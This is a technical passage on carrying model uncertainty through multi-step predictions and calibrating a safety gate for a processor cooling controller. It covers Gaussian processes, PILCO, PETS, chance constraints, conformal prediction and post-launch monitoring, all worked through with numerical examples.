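Suppose a hotter processor draws more current and heats up further, so that an error of 1 °C becomes 1.1 °C a minute later. Each prediction also adds a new error, w, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Starting from a known temperature, the error e follows

eₜ₊₁ = 1.1 eₜ + wₜ.

If the ten new errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the variance after ten steps is

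1 + 1.1² + 1.1⁴ + … + 1.1¹⁸ = 27.3,

which gives a standard deviation of 5.2 °C. But the model may have one unknown error that it repeats at every step, for example because it underestimates the heat from a new kind of job. Nothing cancels then, and the standard deviation is

1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹ = 15.9 °C.

If the predicted temperature after ten minutes is 65 °C, the probability that the actual temperature is above 75 °C at that moment is 2.8 per cent in the independent case and 27 per cent in the repeated case. After one step, the standard deviation is 1 °C in both cases, so the size of the one-step errors doesn't show which case applies.

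Random variation from minute to minute is often close to the independent case. Epistemic uncertainty is closer to the repeated case, because the unknown relation between fan setting and temperature stays the same for all ten minutes. If each source accounts for half of the one-step variance, the standard deviation after ten steps is 11.9 °C.

In a Gaussian process, errors repeat more from step to step when the state moves less. While the temperature stays within a fraction of a length scale, the model makes almost the same error at each step. Once the temperature has moved several length scales, the new error is nearly uncorrelated with the old one.

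### Linearisation

The cheapest way to carry the spread forward is to treat the model as a straight line around the predicted state. Let g(z) be the predicted next temperature when the current one is z, and let σ²(z) be the model's variance for that prediction. If the current temperature has mean μₜ and variance vₜ, the next step has

μₜ₊₁ = g(μₜ)

vₜ₊₁ = g′(μₜ)² vₜ + σ²(μₜ) + σₙ²,

where g′ is the slope of g and σₙ² is the noise variance. In the ten-step example the slope is 1.1. Each step needs only one prediction and one slope, so the cost is little more than that of an ordinary forecast.

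Linearisation fails where the curve bends within the range of likely states. Suppose a sliding damper divides the air between two processors. With the damper in the middle, the hotter processor will reach 65 °C in the next minute. Moving the damper d millimetres to either side deprives one processor of air and adds 0.5d² °C to this temperature. The damper's predicted position is the middle, with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The slope there is zero, so linearisation predicts 65 °C with no spread from the damper's position. If we ignore other sources of error, it gives a zero probability of exceeding 75 °C. The actual probability is 2.5 per cent, because the temperature will exceed 75 °C whenever the damper is more than 4.5 millimetres from the middle.

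*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) warns that linearisation can make the predicted distribution too narrow. Linearisation also evaluates the model's own uncertainty only at the mean, so it misses any increase in σ² for states further from it, where there may be no records.

### Moment matching and PILCO

*Moment matching* averages over all the likely states instead of using only the mean. If z is normally distributed, the next state has

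mean = E[g(z)]

variance = E[σ²(z)] + Var[g(z)] + σₙ².

For a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, the program can calculate the mean and variance of the predicted outcome exactly. It then replaces the outcome's true distribution, which is usually not normal, with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, and repeats the calculation for the next step.

In the damper example, this gives the correct mean (67 °C) and standard deviation (2.8 °C). But because the true distribution has a long upper tail, the normal distribution gives an exceedance probability of only 0.2 per cent, about a tenth of the correct figure.

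*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) used moment matching to teach machines to balance with very little practice. The program learns a *policy*, a rule that chooses each action from the current state. It starts by applying random forces and fitting a Gaussian process to the resulting changes in state. Using the model alone, it predicts the state distributions under a candidate policy, calculates the expected cost, and adjusts the policy to reduce it. When it finds no further improvement, it runs the policy once on the machine, adds the new data and refits the model.

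The program learned to swing up and balance a pendulum on a real cart after 17.5 seconds of experience, at most a tenth of what earlier methods needed. In simulation, it learned to ride a unicycle from about 20 trials, or roughly 30 seconds of experience. The learned policy kept the unicycle upright in about 93 per cent of 1,000 test runs, some of which started from angles that the motors were too weak to correct.

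When Deisenroth and Rasmussen used only the predicted mean, without its spread, in a simulated cart task, learning failed. The early records contained no states near the target, yet the program treated the model's predictions there as certain.

PILCO predicts changes in state, so it predicts no further change when a state is far from its records. This assumption would be optimistic for a processor that is heating up, much like the 60 °C prior for the five-step fan cut.

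The method also treats model error as independent noise at each step, as in the 5.2 °C calculation. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that this can understate the uncertainty, but add that moment matching is typically conservative and that their simulations suggested the predictions were usually not overconfident. However, the damper example shows that the approximation can be too optimistic. Polymenakos (2020), in *Safe Model Based Policy Search*, gives another example, a system that settles at zero from nearby starting points but not from distant ones. As the starting point becomes more uncertain, more trajectories fail to settle, and a moment-matching band of two standard deviations does not include them.

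Moment matching takes more computation than linearisation because it needs a calculation for every pair of records. With 300 records and four state variables, each step needs 90,000 calculations for each of the ten pairings of variables. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* uses a sparse approximation when there are more than 300 records.

### Sampled trajectories and PETS

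A program can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution by simulating many possible futures, or *particles*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) does this with an ensemble of neural networks in a method called PETS. The researchers trained five networks, each on its own random resample of the records, and started 20 particles from the current state. At each step, a network predicts a mean and a variance for each particle's next state, and the program draws the state from that distribution. It scores a sequence of actions by the average reward over the particles, carries out the first action of the best sequence it has found, and plans again.

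The program can assign a new network to each particle at every step or keep the same one for the whole trajectory. Suppose the networks' one-step errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C, each network always makes the same error, and an error grows by a factor of 1.1 per step as before. Assigning a new network at every step makes successive errors independent, so the particles' standard deviation after ten steps is only 5.2 °C. Keeping the same network gives the correct 15.9 °C, because each particle then follows one hypothesis about how the processor behaves. The program should still draw new random variation at every step.

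If each particle keeps the same network throughout its trajectory, the ensemble's variance can also be split in the usual way, into the average variance among particles that share a network and the variance between the networks' average trajectories.

Each trajectory sampled from a Gaussian process also needs to follow a single function f. To ensure this, the program can draw a value of f for the first step, add it to the records as if it were an exact measurement, and then draw the next value given the enlarged set. It removes these additions before starting the next trajectory. With this method, the program has to update the calculation at every step of every trajectory.

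Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks. On the half-cheetah task, which involves a running robot, PETS matched established methods that learn without a predictive model while using 8 times less data than one of them and 125 times less than another. A Gaussian process with moment matching did slightly better on the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, but was too slow for the others.

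The choice of model affected performance more than the way of carrying uncertainty forward, and the more advanced ways brought only minor improvements. The experiments measured average reward under a controller that replanned after every step, typically every hundredth of a second. Keeping one network matters much more for a gate that approves a ten-minute plan, because its decision depends on the tail of the distribution, where the difference between 5.2 and 15.9 °C is important.

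Twenty particles are also too few for a gate. In the damper example, all 20 would stay below the limit about 60 per cent of the time. Estimating a probability of 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 particles. However, an ensemble of five models still represents only five hypotheses, no matter how many particles are used.

### Limits in predictive control

*Model predictive control* plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, measures the result and plans again. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, describe two ways of respecting a limit when the model is uncertain. A robust controller assumes that disturbances stay within fixed bounds and plans for the worst case, which can make it overly cautious. A stochastic controller uses a *chance constraint*, which allows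 a small probability of passing the limit:

P(zₜ > 75 °C) ≤ δ.

For a normal distribution, this means requiring μₜ + βσₜ ≤ 75 °C, where μₜ and σₜ are the predicted mean and standard deviation at step t, and β is the confidence multiplier, 1.64 for δ = 5 per cent. In the ten-step example, the predicted mean at the last step would have to stay below 66.4 °C if the errors are independent and below 48.8 °C if the same error repeats. The 48.8 °C limit could rule out almost every cut.

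Much of that caution comes from treating the plan as fixed. A controller that measures the temperature each minute and adjusts the fan can correct errors along the way. If its corrections halve the error at each step, instead of letting it grow by a factor of 1.1, the standard deviation after ten steps is 1.2 °C for independent errors and 2.0 °C for a repeated one. The prediction should therefore include the policy's future corrections, as PILCO's does. The corrections no longer reduce the error if the fan is already at full power or the sensor fails.

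Scampicchio and colleagues list three main difficulties: the computation that large data sets require, the approximations needed to carry uncertainty forward, and the need to prove that the controller will keep to its limits in operation. The proof must also show that an acceptable plan will still exist after each action. A cut in fan speed could satisfy every predicted limit and still leave the processor so hot that no fan setting would be safe if a heavy job arrived.

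Bethge, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Gaussian-Process-Supported Dynamical Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied chance constraints to a self-driving car at a junction without traffic lights. They fitted separate Gaussian processes to recordings of human drivers turning left, turning right and going straight on. The controller predicts the other car's position for each manoeuvre, propagates the uncertainty forward by linearisation, and increases the safety distance as the predicted uncertainty grows. It stops considering a manoeuvre once its estimated probability falls below a threshold.

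Under their assumptions, the probability of keeping the safety distance at a given time step is at least 1 − ω − q, where ω is the allowed chance that the other car leaves its predicted region and q is the total probability of the discarded manoeuvres. With ω at 5 per cent and q at 2 per cent, this is 93 per cent. The guarantee requires an accurate predicted spread, which is difficult to get for human drivers. A driver who is faster than average probably stays faster throughout the crossing, and the linearised formula has no term for this repeated error.

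### A limit on each step or on the whole path

If the probability of a violation is limited to 5 per cent at each of ten steps, the probability of at least one violation in the whole plan can be as high as 50 per cent. With a 5 per cent probability at every step, the total is 50 per cent if no two violations ever happen together, 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if violations at different steps are independent, and 5 per cent if they always happen together. A builder who doesn't know how the violations are related can allow only 0.5 per cent at each step. This guarantees at most 5 per cent for the whole plan but raises the multiplier from 1.64 to 2.58.

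The guarantee at the junction subtracts the 5 per cent once for each time step and the probability of the discarded manoeuvres once overall. The guaranteed probability of keeping the safety distance therefore falls from 93 per cent for one step to 48 per cent over ten. The real probability is likely to be much higher, because violations at neighbouring steps tend to coincide.

Suppose the predicted temperature in the ten-step example is 65 °C throughout. With one repeated error, the deviation grows steadily in one direction, so a path that ever passes the 75 °C limit is also above it at the end. The probability of passing the limit at some point is therefore 27 per cent, the same as for the last step. With independent errors, a path can pass the limit and come back, so the probability is between 2.8 per cent, the figure for the last step, and 5.6 per cent, the sum over all ten steps. Sampled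 trajectories make such bounds unnecessary, because the program can count the share that pass the limit at any point.

### Certifying a policy before it runs

A gate can check a whole policy in the same way as a single action. Polymenakos extended PILCO so that the program predicts each candidate policy's probability of a safe run. The program runs a policy on the real system only if that probability is at least 0.9. If a policy fails the check, the program increases the penalty for risk and searches again. It can reduce the penalty later if the increase has made the policies too cautious.

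One test simulated two cars approaching a junction. In one training run, the program rejected its first five policies before finding some that were safe enough. In another, it had not found one after 20 attempts, but the cars did not collide because the program never ran the policies it rejected.

A threshold of 0.9 is lenient if the system will run many policies. If 15 policies each had a 90 per cent chance of a safe run, and the runs were independent, the probability of at least one violation would be 79 per cent. The certificate also relies on the Gaussian process's estimate of its own uncertainty. Polymenakos explicitly does not bound the model's error, which would require further assumptions about the real system.

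Some requirements involve the order of events as well as a single limit. For example, a system might have to reach its target with a probability of at least 95 per cent without first entering an unsafe region. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, express such requirements in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Their program divides the possible states into cells and uses the Gaussian process to bound the probability of moving from each cell to every other. Existing verification software then sorts the starting states into those that certainly, possibly or never meet the requirement.

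A gate could let the policy run from the first group and pass the "possibly" cases to a person. Smaller cells can settle more of those cases but take more computation. Dividing each state variable into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells for four variables and ten billion for ten. The method also assumes that the unknown function is compatible with the chosen kernel and has a known bound on its complexity.

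### Recent bounds on whole trajectories

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) constructs a region that contains the whole true trajectory with high probability. It samples complete functions from the Gaussian process and computes the trajectory that each one predicts. With enough samples, at least one sampled function is probably within a small distance ε of the true function. The method then widens the region around each trajectory to allow for ε and random noise.

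The widening requires two assumptions: the noise never exceeds a fixed size, and a difference between two states grows by at most a known factor per step. If that factor is 1.1 and ε and the noise together add at most 0.1 °C per step, a simple worst-case calculation widens the region by 1.6 °C after ten steps. If they add at most 1 °C per step, it widens by 15.9 °C, as in the repeated-error calculation. More samples can reduce ε but not the noise.

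*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) also samples complete functions, but allows distributions other than Gaussian processes, including some that produce sudden jumps. The lowest and highest sampled values at each point form the edges of a band, and the paper calculates how many samples are enough for the band to contain the unknown function with a chosen probability. The band covers the results of different controller settings, not the states along one trajectory. The researchers used this method to tune the controller of a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, trying new settings over 20 rounds without a safety violation.

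A similar count works for sampled trajectories. If the true probability of passing the limit were 5 per cent or more, the chance that 135 independent trajectories would all stay below it would be less than one in a thousand. With 135 safe trajectories, a gate can therefore put the probability below 5 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. Putting it below 1 per cent takes 688. This confidence accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the real trajectory comes from the same distribution as the samples. If the model has the wrong length scale or omits the inlet temperature, all 688 trajectories can be safe and the processor can still overheat.

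## Checking and correcting the uncertainty against recorded outcomes

To find out whether a predicted standard deviation of 3 °C is realistic, the builder has to compare predictions with recorded outcomes that were not used to fit the model. Simulated trajectories are not enough for this check because they show only what the model predicts.

### Coverage on later records

The builder first fits the model to the older records and uses it to predict the most recent ones, which were held back. A random split would make the test too easy, because a test trial would often fall between training records from a few minutes earlier and later, with nearly the same load and air temperature. A working controller has only earlier records to predict from.

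Testing a model's intervals on its training records can be meaningless. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) considers a Gaussian process without noise, whose predicted curve passes through every training record. At those points the intervals shrink to the recorded value, so they always contain it, whatever the confidence level.

The next step is to compare the stated coverage of the intervals with the share of held-out outcomes that fall inside them. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, did this on simulated data and on records of the performance of 209 computer processors. The table shows how often the Gaussian process's intervals missed:

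| Data | 90% intervals | 95% intervals | 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, correct model | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Simulated, one reading in ten much noisier | 8.5% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Processor performance | 12.6% | 9.3% | 5.6% |

On the processor data, outcomes fell outside the 99 per cent intervals more than five times as often as they should have. In the second row, the 90 per cent intervals were slightly too wide, but outcomes fell outside the 99 per cent intervals more than twice as often as they should have. A gate that tolerates a 1 per cent risk depends on the far tail of the distribution, so the builder needs to test the intervals at that level.

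Checking coverage takes many records. With 200 held-out cases and a true coverage of 95 per cent, the measured coverage can range from about 92 to 98 per cent by chance alone. Accurate 99 per cent intervals would miss only two of the 200 outcomes on average.

### Standardised errors

Coverage does not show in which direction the model errs. For that, the builder can plot the standardised errors,

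z = (y − μ(x)) / σ(x),

where σ(x) includes the noise. If the predictions are right and normally distributed, about 68 per cent of the values lie between −1 and 1, and they show no pattern when plotted against time, load or the size of the cut. Values that creep upwards every summer suggest that the model lacks the air temperature as an input.

A related plot uses the *probability integral transform*, the probability that the model gave to values below the actual outcome. In a calibrated model, these probabilities form a flat histogram between 0 and 1. A U-shaped histogram means the predicted spread is too narrow, and a hump in the middle means it is too wide. The right-hand end matters most for the fan because it contains the peaks that were hotter than predicted. Out of 1,000 intervals with a stated coverage of 95 per cent, 50 might miss, all of them on the hot side. Coverage would match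 the stated 95 per cent, even though only 25 misses should be on that side.

A model can pass these tests and still be useless. Pion and Vazquez give an example in which the true value is always the same, while the predicted mean varies from place to place by as much as the stated spread. In the cooling example, the real peak might always be 70 °C, while the predicted means scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the same standard deviation the model gives for each prediction. All the intervals then have the right coverage on average. But the model gives an exceedance probability of 63 per cent when it predicts 76 °C and 0.1 per cent when it predicts 66 °C, although the true probability is zero in both cases.

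### Scoring the whole distribution

Scoring rules reward a prediction for being narrow as well as for being right. The *log score* is −log f(y), where f is the predicted probability density and y the actual outcome. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is

∫ (F(u) − 1{u ≥ y})² du,

where F(u) is the predicted probability of an outcome of at most u, and 1{u ≥ y} is 1 if u is at least y and 0 otherwise. It is in the same units as the outcome, and for a prediction of a single value it equals the absolute error. Lower is better for both, and in both cases the true distribution has the best expected score.

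Suppose that two models predict a peak of 72 °C, one with a standard deviation of 1 °C and the other with 3 °C:

| Actual peak | Log score, 1 °C | Log score, 3 °C | CRPS, 1 °C | CRPS, 3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.5 °C | 1.04 | 2.03 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 76 °C | 8.92 | 2.91 | 3.44 | 2.56 |

Under the log score, one peak of 76 °C cancels the advantage that the narrow model gains from about six peaks of 72.5 °C. Under the CRPS, it cancels the advantage gained from only two. The log score is therefore better at exposing overconfidence, but a single faulty reading can dominate it.

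A model can predict means accurately while its predictive distributions are poorly calibrated. Pion and Vazquez found this on a standard test function when they used the settings with the highest marginal likelihood. One of their corrections keeps the mean but replaces the normal distribution with one whose tails can be heavier or lighter. They fit this distribution to standardised errors from cross-validation. The result is smooth, and a gate can still use it to calculate an exceedance probability.

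### Rare contexts and predictions near the limit

All these measures are averages, and most of the actions they cover are routine. Suppose the intervals for 50 of 1,000 held-out actions miss the recorded outcome, which matches a stated coverage of 95 per cent. If 50 of the 1,000 actions are deep cuts and they account for 21 of the misses, coverage is 58 per cent for deep cuts and 97 per cent for the other actions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes this pattern, in which intervals reach their stated coverage on average but errors are concentrated where data are sparse.

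The builder should therefore repeat the tests for each kind of context. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) uses *worst-slab coverage*, the lowest coverage among several separate groups of cases. When the groups are small, this figure can be low by chance. If a model with a true coverage of 95 per cent is tested on 20 groups of 50 cases, at least one group will more likely than not show coverage of 88 per cent or less.

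The builder should also repeat the tests near the limit, choosing cases by their predicted probability of exceeding it rather than by their actual outcome. Testing only the cases that exceeded the limit would make a correct model look biased. If a model correctly predicts 72 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, every peak above 75 °C is more than one standard deviation higher than predicted. Among 400 actions with an average predicted probability of 1 per cent, about four should exceed 75 °C. If twelve do, the model underestimates the risk in the cases where the gate relies on it.

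### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses errors on held-out cases to correct the width of the intervals. Its guarantee holds even if the kernel is wrong or the errors are not normal. The simplest version, *split* conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Fit the outcome model to one part of the records.
2. For each of n other records, the *calibration cases*, calculate the score s = |y − μ(x)| / σ(x).
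3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted share of misses and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new action, predict the interval from μ(x) − qσ(x) to μ(x) + qσ(x).

With 99 calibration cases and a 95 per cent target, k is 95, so q is the 95th smallest score. Suppose q is 2.6. For an action with a predicted peak of 70 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, a normal distribution gives a 95 per cent interval of 66.1 to 73.9 °C, which is entirely below the limit. The conformal interval is 64.8 to 75.2 °C, which includes the limit.

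The method works because the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. For a 99 per cent interval, k is 99 and q is the largest score. With 98 cases, k is still 99, but there is no 99th score, so the interval is infinite. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) gives the minimum number of cases for a finite interval with coverage β as ⌈β/(1 − β)⌉, which is 19 for 95 per cent, 99 for 99 per cent and 999 for 99.9 per cent.

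Only the upper bound matters for the fan. If the builder leaves out the absolute value in step 2, the same ranking gives a temperature that the peak exceeds in at most 5 per cent of cases. The builder can also estimate the probability that the peak reaches 75 by counting the calibration scores that are at least (75 − μ(x))/σ(x), adding one and dividing by n + 1. With 99 cases, this estimate is always at least 1 per cent, even if the model's own probability is much smaller.

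*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method with a different score to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. This score is the actual error minus the predicted error, so the correction adds the same amount to every bound instead of multiplying each bound by a factor. The agent follows a plan only if its predicted advantage over a reference plan exceeds the bound on the model's error plus an allowance for estimation error.

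### What the guarantee covers

The ranking argument assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This assumption replaces those about the unknown function that other bounds require, but it can easily fail in a control system. Calibration cases from winter are not exchangeable with a proposal in July, and dust may slowly change how the processor responds to the same fan setting.

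Even with exchangeable data, the 95 per cent coverage is an average over new cases and over possible calibration sets. A builder has only one calibration set. If it contains 99 cases, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that the true coverage of later intervals is below 91 per cent.

Jin and Ren (2024) note in *Confidence on the Focal* that no method can guarantee coverage in every individual context with finite intervals unless it makes assumptions about the data's distribution. A builder can guarantee coverage for a few broad groups by calibrating each one separately. Each group then needs at least 19 cases of its own for a 95 per cent interval, or 99 for a 99 per cent interval, and deep cuts may not have that many.

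### Conformal intervals for Gaussian processes

When there are few records, splitting them leaves even fewer for fitting and for calibration. Papadopoulos avoids the split with *full* conformal prediction, which uses every record for both. For each candidate value of the new outcome, the program adds that value to the records as if it had happened. It then predicts each record from all the others, divides each error by its predicted standard deviation, and keeps the candidate if its scaled error is not among the most extreme.

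The program has to check only a finite list of candidate temperatures rather than every possible one, because a Gaussian process's predicted means are weighted sums of the recorded outcomes. As the candidate temperature changes, its rank relative to any one record can therefore change at no more than two points.

On the processor data, the ordinary 95 and 99 per cent intervals had missed 9.3 and 5.6 per cent of outcomes. The conformal intervals missed 5.2 and 1.1 per cent, but were 27 and 49 per cent wider on average. On the simulated data, where the model was correct and no correction was needed, they were about as wide as the ordinary intervals. One of the methods that set records aside for calibration produced infinitely wide 99 per cent intervals on the processor data.

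### How a gate changes coverage

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 intervals miss the outcome, and that the gate passes 400 of the actions. If 40 of the misses are among the passed actions, coverage is 90 per cent for the executed actions and about 98 per cent for the blocked ones. Overall coverage is the intended 95 per cent, but twice as many executed actions as expected have outcomes outside their intervals.

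Misses can concentrate in this way because a gate is more likely to pass an action when the model's error is optimistic. Suppose that two cuts would both lead to 77 °C, and the model predicts 70 °C for one and 78 °C for the other. The gate passes the first, whose prediction is 7 °C too low, and blocks the second. After this selection, the executed actions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

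Jin and Ren describe a drug-discovery data set with prediction sets designed to be wrong 1 per cent of the time. For the compounds that looked most promising, those whose set contained only "active", more than 30 per cent of the sets were wrong.

Blocking actions with wide intervals may not help. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) tested neural networks that predict intervals on 18 tabular data sets. Interval width was fairly good at identifying large errors in the predicted value (AUC 0.72), but worse than guessing at identifying intervals that missed the outcome (AUC 0.38), because a wide interval is more likely to contain it. A gate based on width would therefore tend to keep the narrow intervals that miss.

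Rubi and Katz instead trained two gates together with the network, one to reject likely misses and the other to reject poor estimates within the interval. Their method beat selection by width on all 18 data sets, using a score that penalises both width and misses. The advantage disappeared when outcomes were nearly deterministic. The training penalises low coverage among accepted cases but doesn't guarantee a minimum level of coverage.

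### Calibrating for the actions that pass

Jin and Ren restore the guarantee by comparing a selected case only with calibration cases that would have passed the same selection. If the gate depends only on the context, the action and the fitted model, the builder runs it on the calibration cases and discards those it blocks. If 40 of 99 cases remain, for example, the 95 per cent interval uses the 39th smallest of their scores. If the gate compares proposals with one another, for example by allowing only the ten most promising to be executed, the program must substitute each calibration case for the new proposal and check whether the gate would have selected it.

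If a gate uses the corrected intervals to select again, the same problem recurs. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* uses a fresh batch of calibration cases for each round and keeps only those that passed the earlier rounds. If 40 per cent pass each round, the batch needs about 250 cases to give a finite 99 per cent interval after one round and about 620 after two.

#### Controlling the expected loss

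A gate can also calibrate its threshold directly. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes *conformal risk control*, which limits the expected value of a bounded loss, again assuming exchangeable data. The builder needs a setting, λ, that can only reduce the loss as it increases. For the fan, λ could be the safety margin that the gate requires below 75 °C. The builder chooses the smallest λ for which

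total loss on the n calibration cases ≤ (n + 1)α − B,

where α is the permitted average loss and B is the largest possible loss in one case. Subtracting B allows for the worst result in the new case. If an executed action that passes the limit has a loss of 1, and everything else has a loss of 0, then with 99 cases and α at 5 per cent the gate may allow at most four such actions. The builder needs to know the outcomes of all the calibration actions, including those that the new gate would block.

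The average includes blocked actions, whose loss is zero. If the gate passes only 10 per cent of proposals, an overall rate of 5 per cent could mean that half of the executed actions exceed the limit. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes *marginal* deployment risk, averaged over all proposals, from *selective* deployment risk, averaged over only the executed actions, and gives a procedure for controlling each. Zhu and colleagues' main guarantee is marginal and bounds the chance that the agent both adopts a new plan and gains nothing from it. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses selective risk in two stages, first choosing which cases to accept and then controlling the risk among them.

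*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) shows that the choice of calibration method can strongly affect a gate that sends some inputs to a simpler model. At strict tolerances, a conformal regression method passed between 0.1 and 3 per cent of inputs, and 8 to 51 per cent of those violated the tolerance. A conformal method applied to the gate itself passed no inputs in this range. At zero tolerance, it passed only 0.3 per cent of inputs, although 43 per cent were safe.

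Calibration cannot supply missing information. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) finds that adjusting the threshold does not fix a gate whose confidence score is unrelated to the real source of error. If the fan controller has no air temperature reading, recalibration can widen all its intervals, but the gate still cannot identify which afternoons are hot.

### When conditions change

The mix of proposals may change while the equipment stays the same. In the earlier example, deep cuts made up 5 per cent of the cases, and their coverage was 58 per cent. If they rise to 20 per cent of proposals, overall coverage falls from 95 to 89 per cent. The builder can correct for this by raising deep cuts' share of the weight in the calibration from 5 to 20 per cent, provided there are enough of them. Reweighting does not help if dust has made every cut 2 °C hotter, because none of the old cases show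 the new behaviour.

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), adjusts the intervals as outcomes arrive. After each one, the program updates the share of misses that it aims for:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5 per cent and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A success raises it by 0.05 points, so 19 successes cancel one miss. After six misses in a row, starting from 5 per cent, αₜ is below zero and the next interval is infinite. A gate would then block everything.

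The share of misses slowly approaches 5 per cent, however the data change. With these settings, it is guaranteed to be within 9.6 percentage points of that target after 1,000 outcomes and within about 1 point after 10,000. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the stream. The intervals could miss on every hot afternoon and still meet the guarantee by missing less often at night.

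Selection causes the same problem here as with a fixed calibration set. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) gives an example in which ordinary conformal sets have an acceptable error rate over the whole stream but an unacceptable one among the selected cases, so it measures the share of misses among selected cases only.

### Monitoring after launch

Once the gate is in use, the builder can keep counting misses among executed actions. If the 95 per cent intervals are right for those actions, 200 of them should produce about ten misses, and 20 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The builder should also check whether many more proposals suddenly have a large standard deviation, or whether the gate starts blocking a much larger share of them. Either may be a sign that conditions have changed, even if no outcome has yet fallen outside its interval.

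Blocked actions yield no outcomes, so this record is one-sided. If the model underestimates the heat from a cut, the gate allows the cut, the sensor records a high peak and the next fit corrects the error. An overestimate can persist indefinitely because the gate blocks the cut. The builder also can't infer much about 600 blocked actions from good results among 400 executed ones, so those results don't justify a looser threshold. Releasing a small random share of the milder blocked actions would provide some of the missing outcomes.

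Other systems have the opposite gap. An automated filter, for example, may pass most messages unchecked and escalate the rest to a person for review. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that can either make a prediction or ask for the correct answer, but never learn whether a prediction they made was right. Its method asks at random and gives each answer a weight inversely proportional to the probability of asking. In a stream of T cases, it asks in about a T^(−1/3) share of them, which is 100 questions in 1,000 cases or 10,000 in a million. As T grows, the possible shortfall from the target coverage shrinks at the same rate as this share.

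The questions have to be random because the cases a gate escalates are not typical of those it passes. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a cleverer way of choosing when to ask cannot improve the worst-case guarantee, although it may help when the data have a pattern. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which the program learns the true answer only if its prediction set contained it.

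#### What a record without failures proves

A gate may run for weeks without any executed action exceeding the limit. Its failure rate can then be bounded in the same way as for sampled trajectories that all stay below the limit. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is 4.9 per cent, so a record with no failures still allows a rate of about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For a controller that acts every five minutes, that is almost three failures a day. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent at the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

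Repeated checks need stricter standards, because each one is another chance to be wrong. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) face the same problem in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, where they simulate measurement noise to find a bound that must hold at every step of a search. They allow an error probability of 6κ/(π²t²) at step t, which keeps the total at most κ over any number of steps. To rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent with κ at 5 per cent, a builder who used this schedule for monthly checks would need 348 trials without a failure at the first check and 806 at the tenth.

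The trials also have to be independent and typical of later use. Three hundred cuts made during one cool week share the same weather, jobs and air filter condition, so they provide much less evidence than 300 cuts spread over a year.

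## Choosing when to act, ask, wait or refuse

A well-calibrated predictive distribution gives the probability of each outcome, but the builder still has to choose a rule for deciding whether to act, ask, wait or refuse. Different rules can lead to opposite responses to the same prediction. The best response also depends on how bad a mistake, a question or a delay would be.

### Four rules applied to three proposals

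Suppose the controller has three proposals. Two are the precise but dangerous one and the vague but harmless one from earlier: switching the fan off under full load, and a cut on an unfamiliar but lightly loaded processor. The third is a moderate cut on a busy processor. The table below gives each predicted peak and its standard deviation, noise included, for normal distributions. The gate could use any of four rules:

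- *Variance ceiling*: act if the predicted variance, σ², is at most 4.
- *Bound*: act if μ + βσ is at most 75 °C, with the confidence multiplier β set to 1.64.
- *Exceedance ceiling*: act if the exceedance probability is at most 5 per cent.
- *Expected cost*: choose the cheaper of acting and asking, where passing the limit costs 1,000 points and asking a person costs 20.

| Proposal | Variance ceiling | Bound | Exceedance ceiling | Expected cost |
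|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan off (90 °C ± 0.5) | Act (0.25) | Block (90.8 °C) | Block (100%) | Ask (1,000) |
| Unfamiliar processor (50 °C ± 5) | Block (25) | Act (58.2 °C) | Act (0.00003%) | Act (0) |
| Moderate cut (72 °C ± 1.5) | Act (2.25) | Act (74.5 °C) | Act (2.3%) | Ask (23) |

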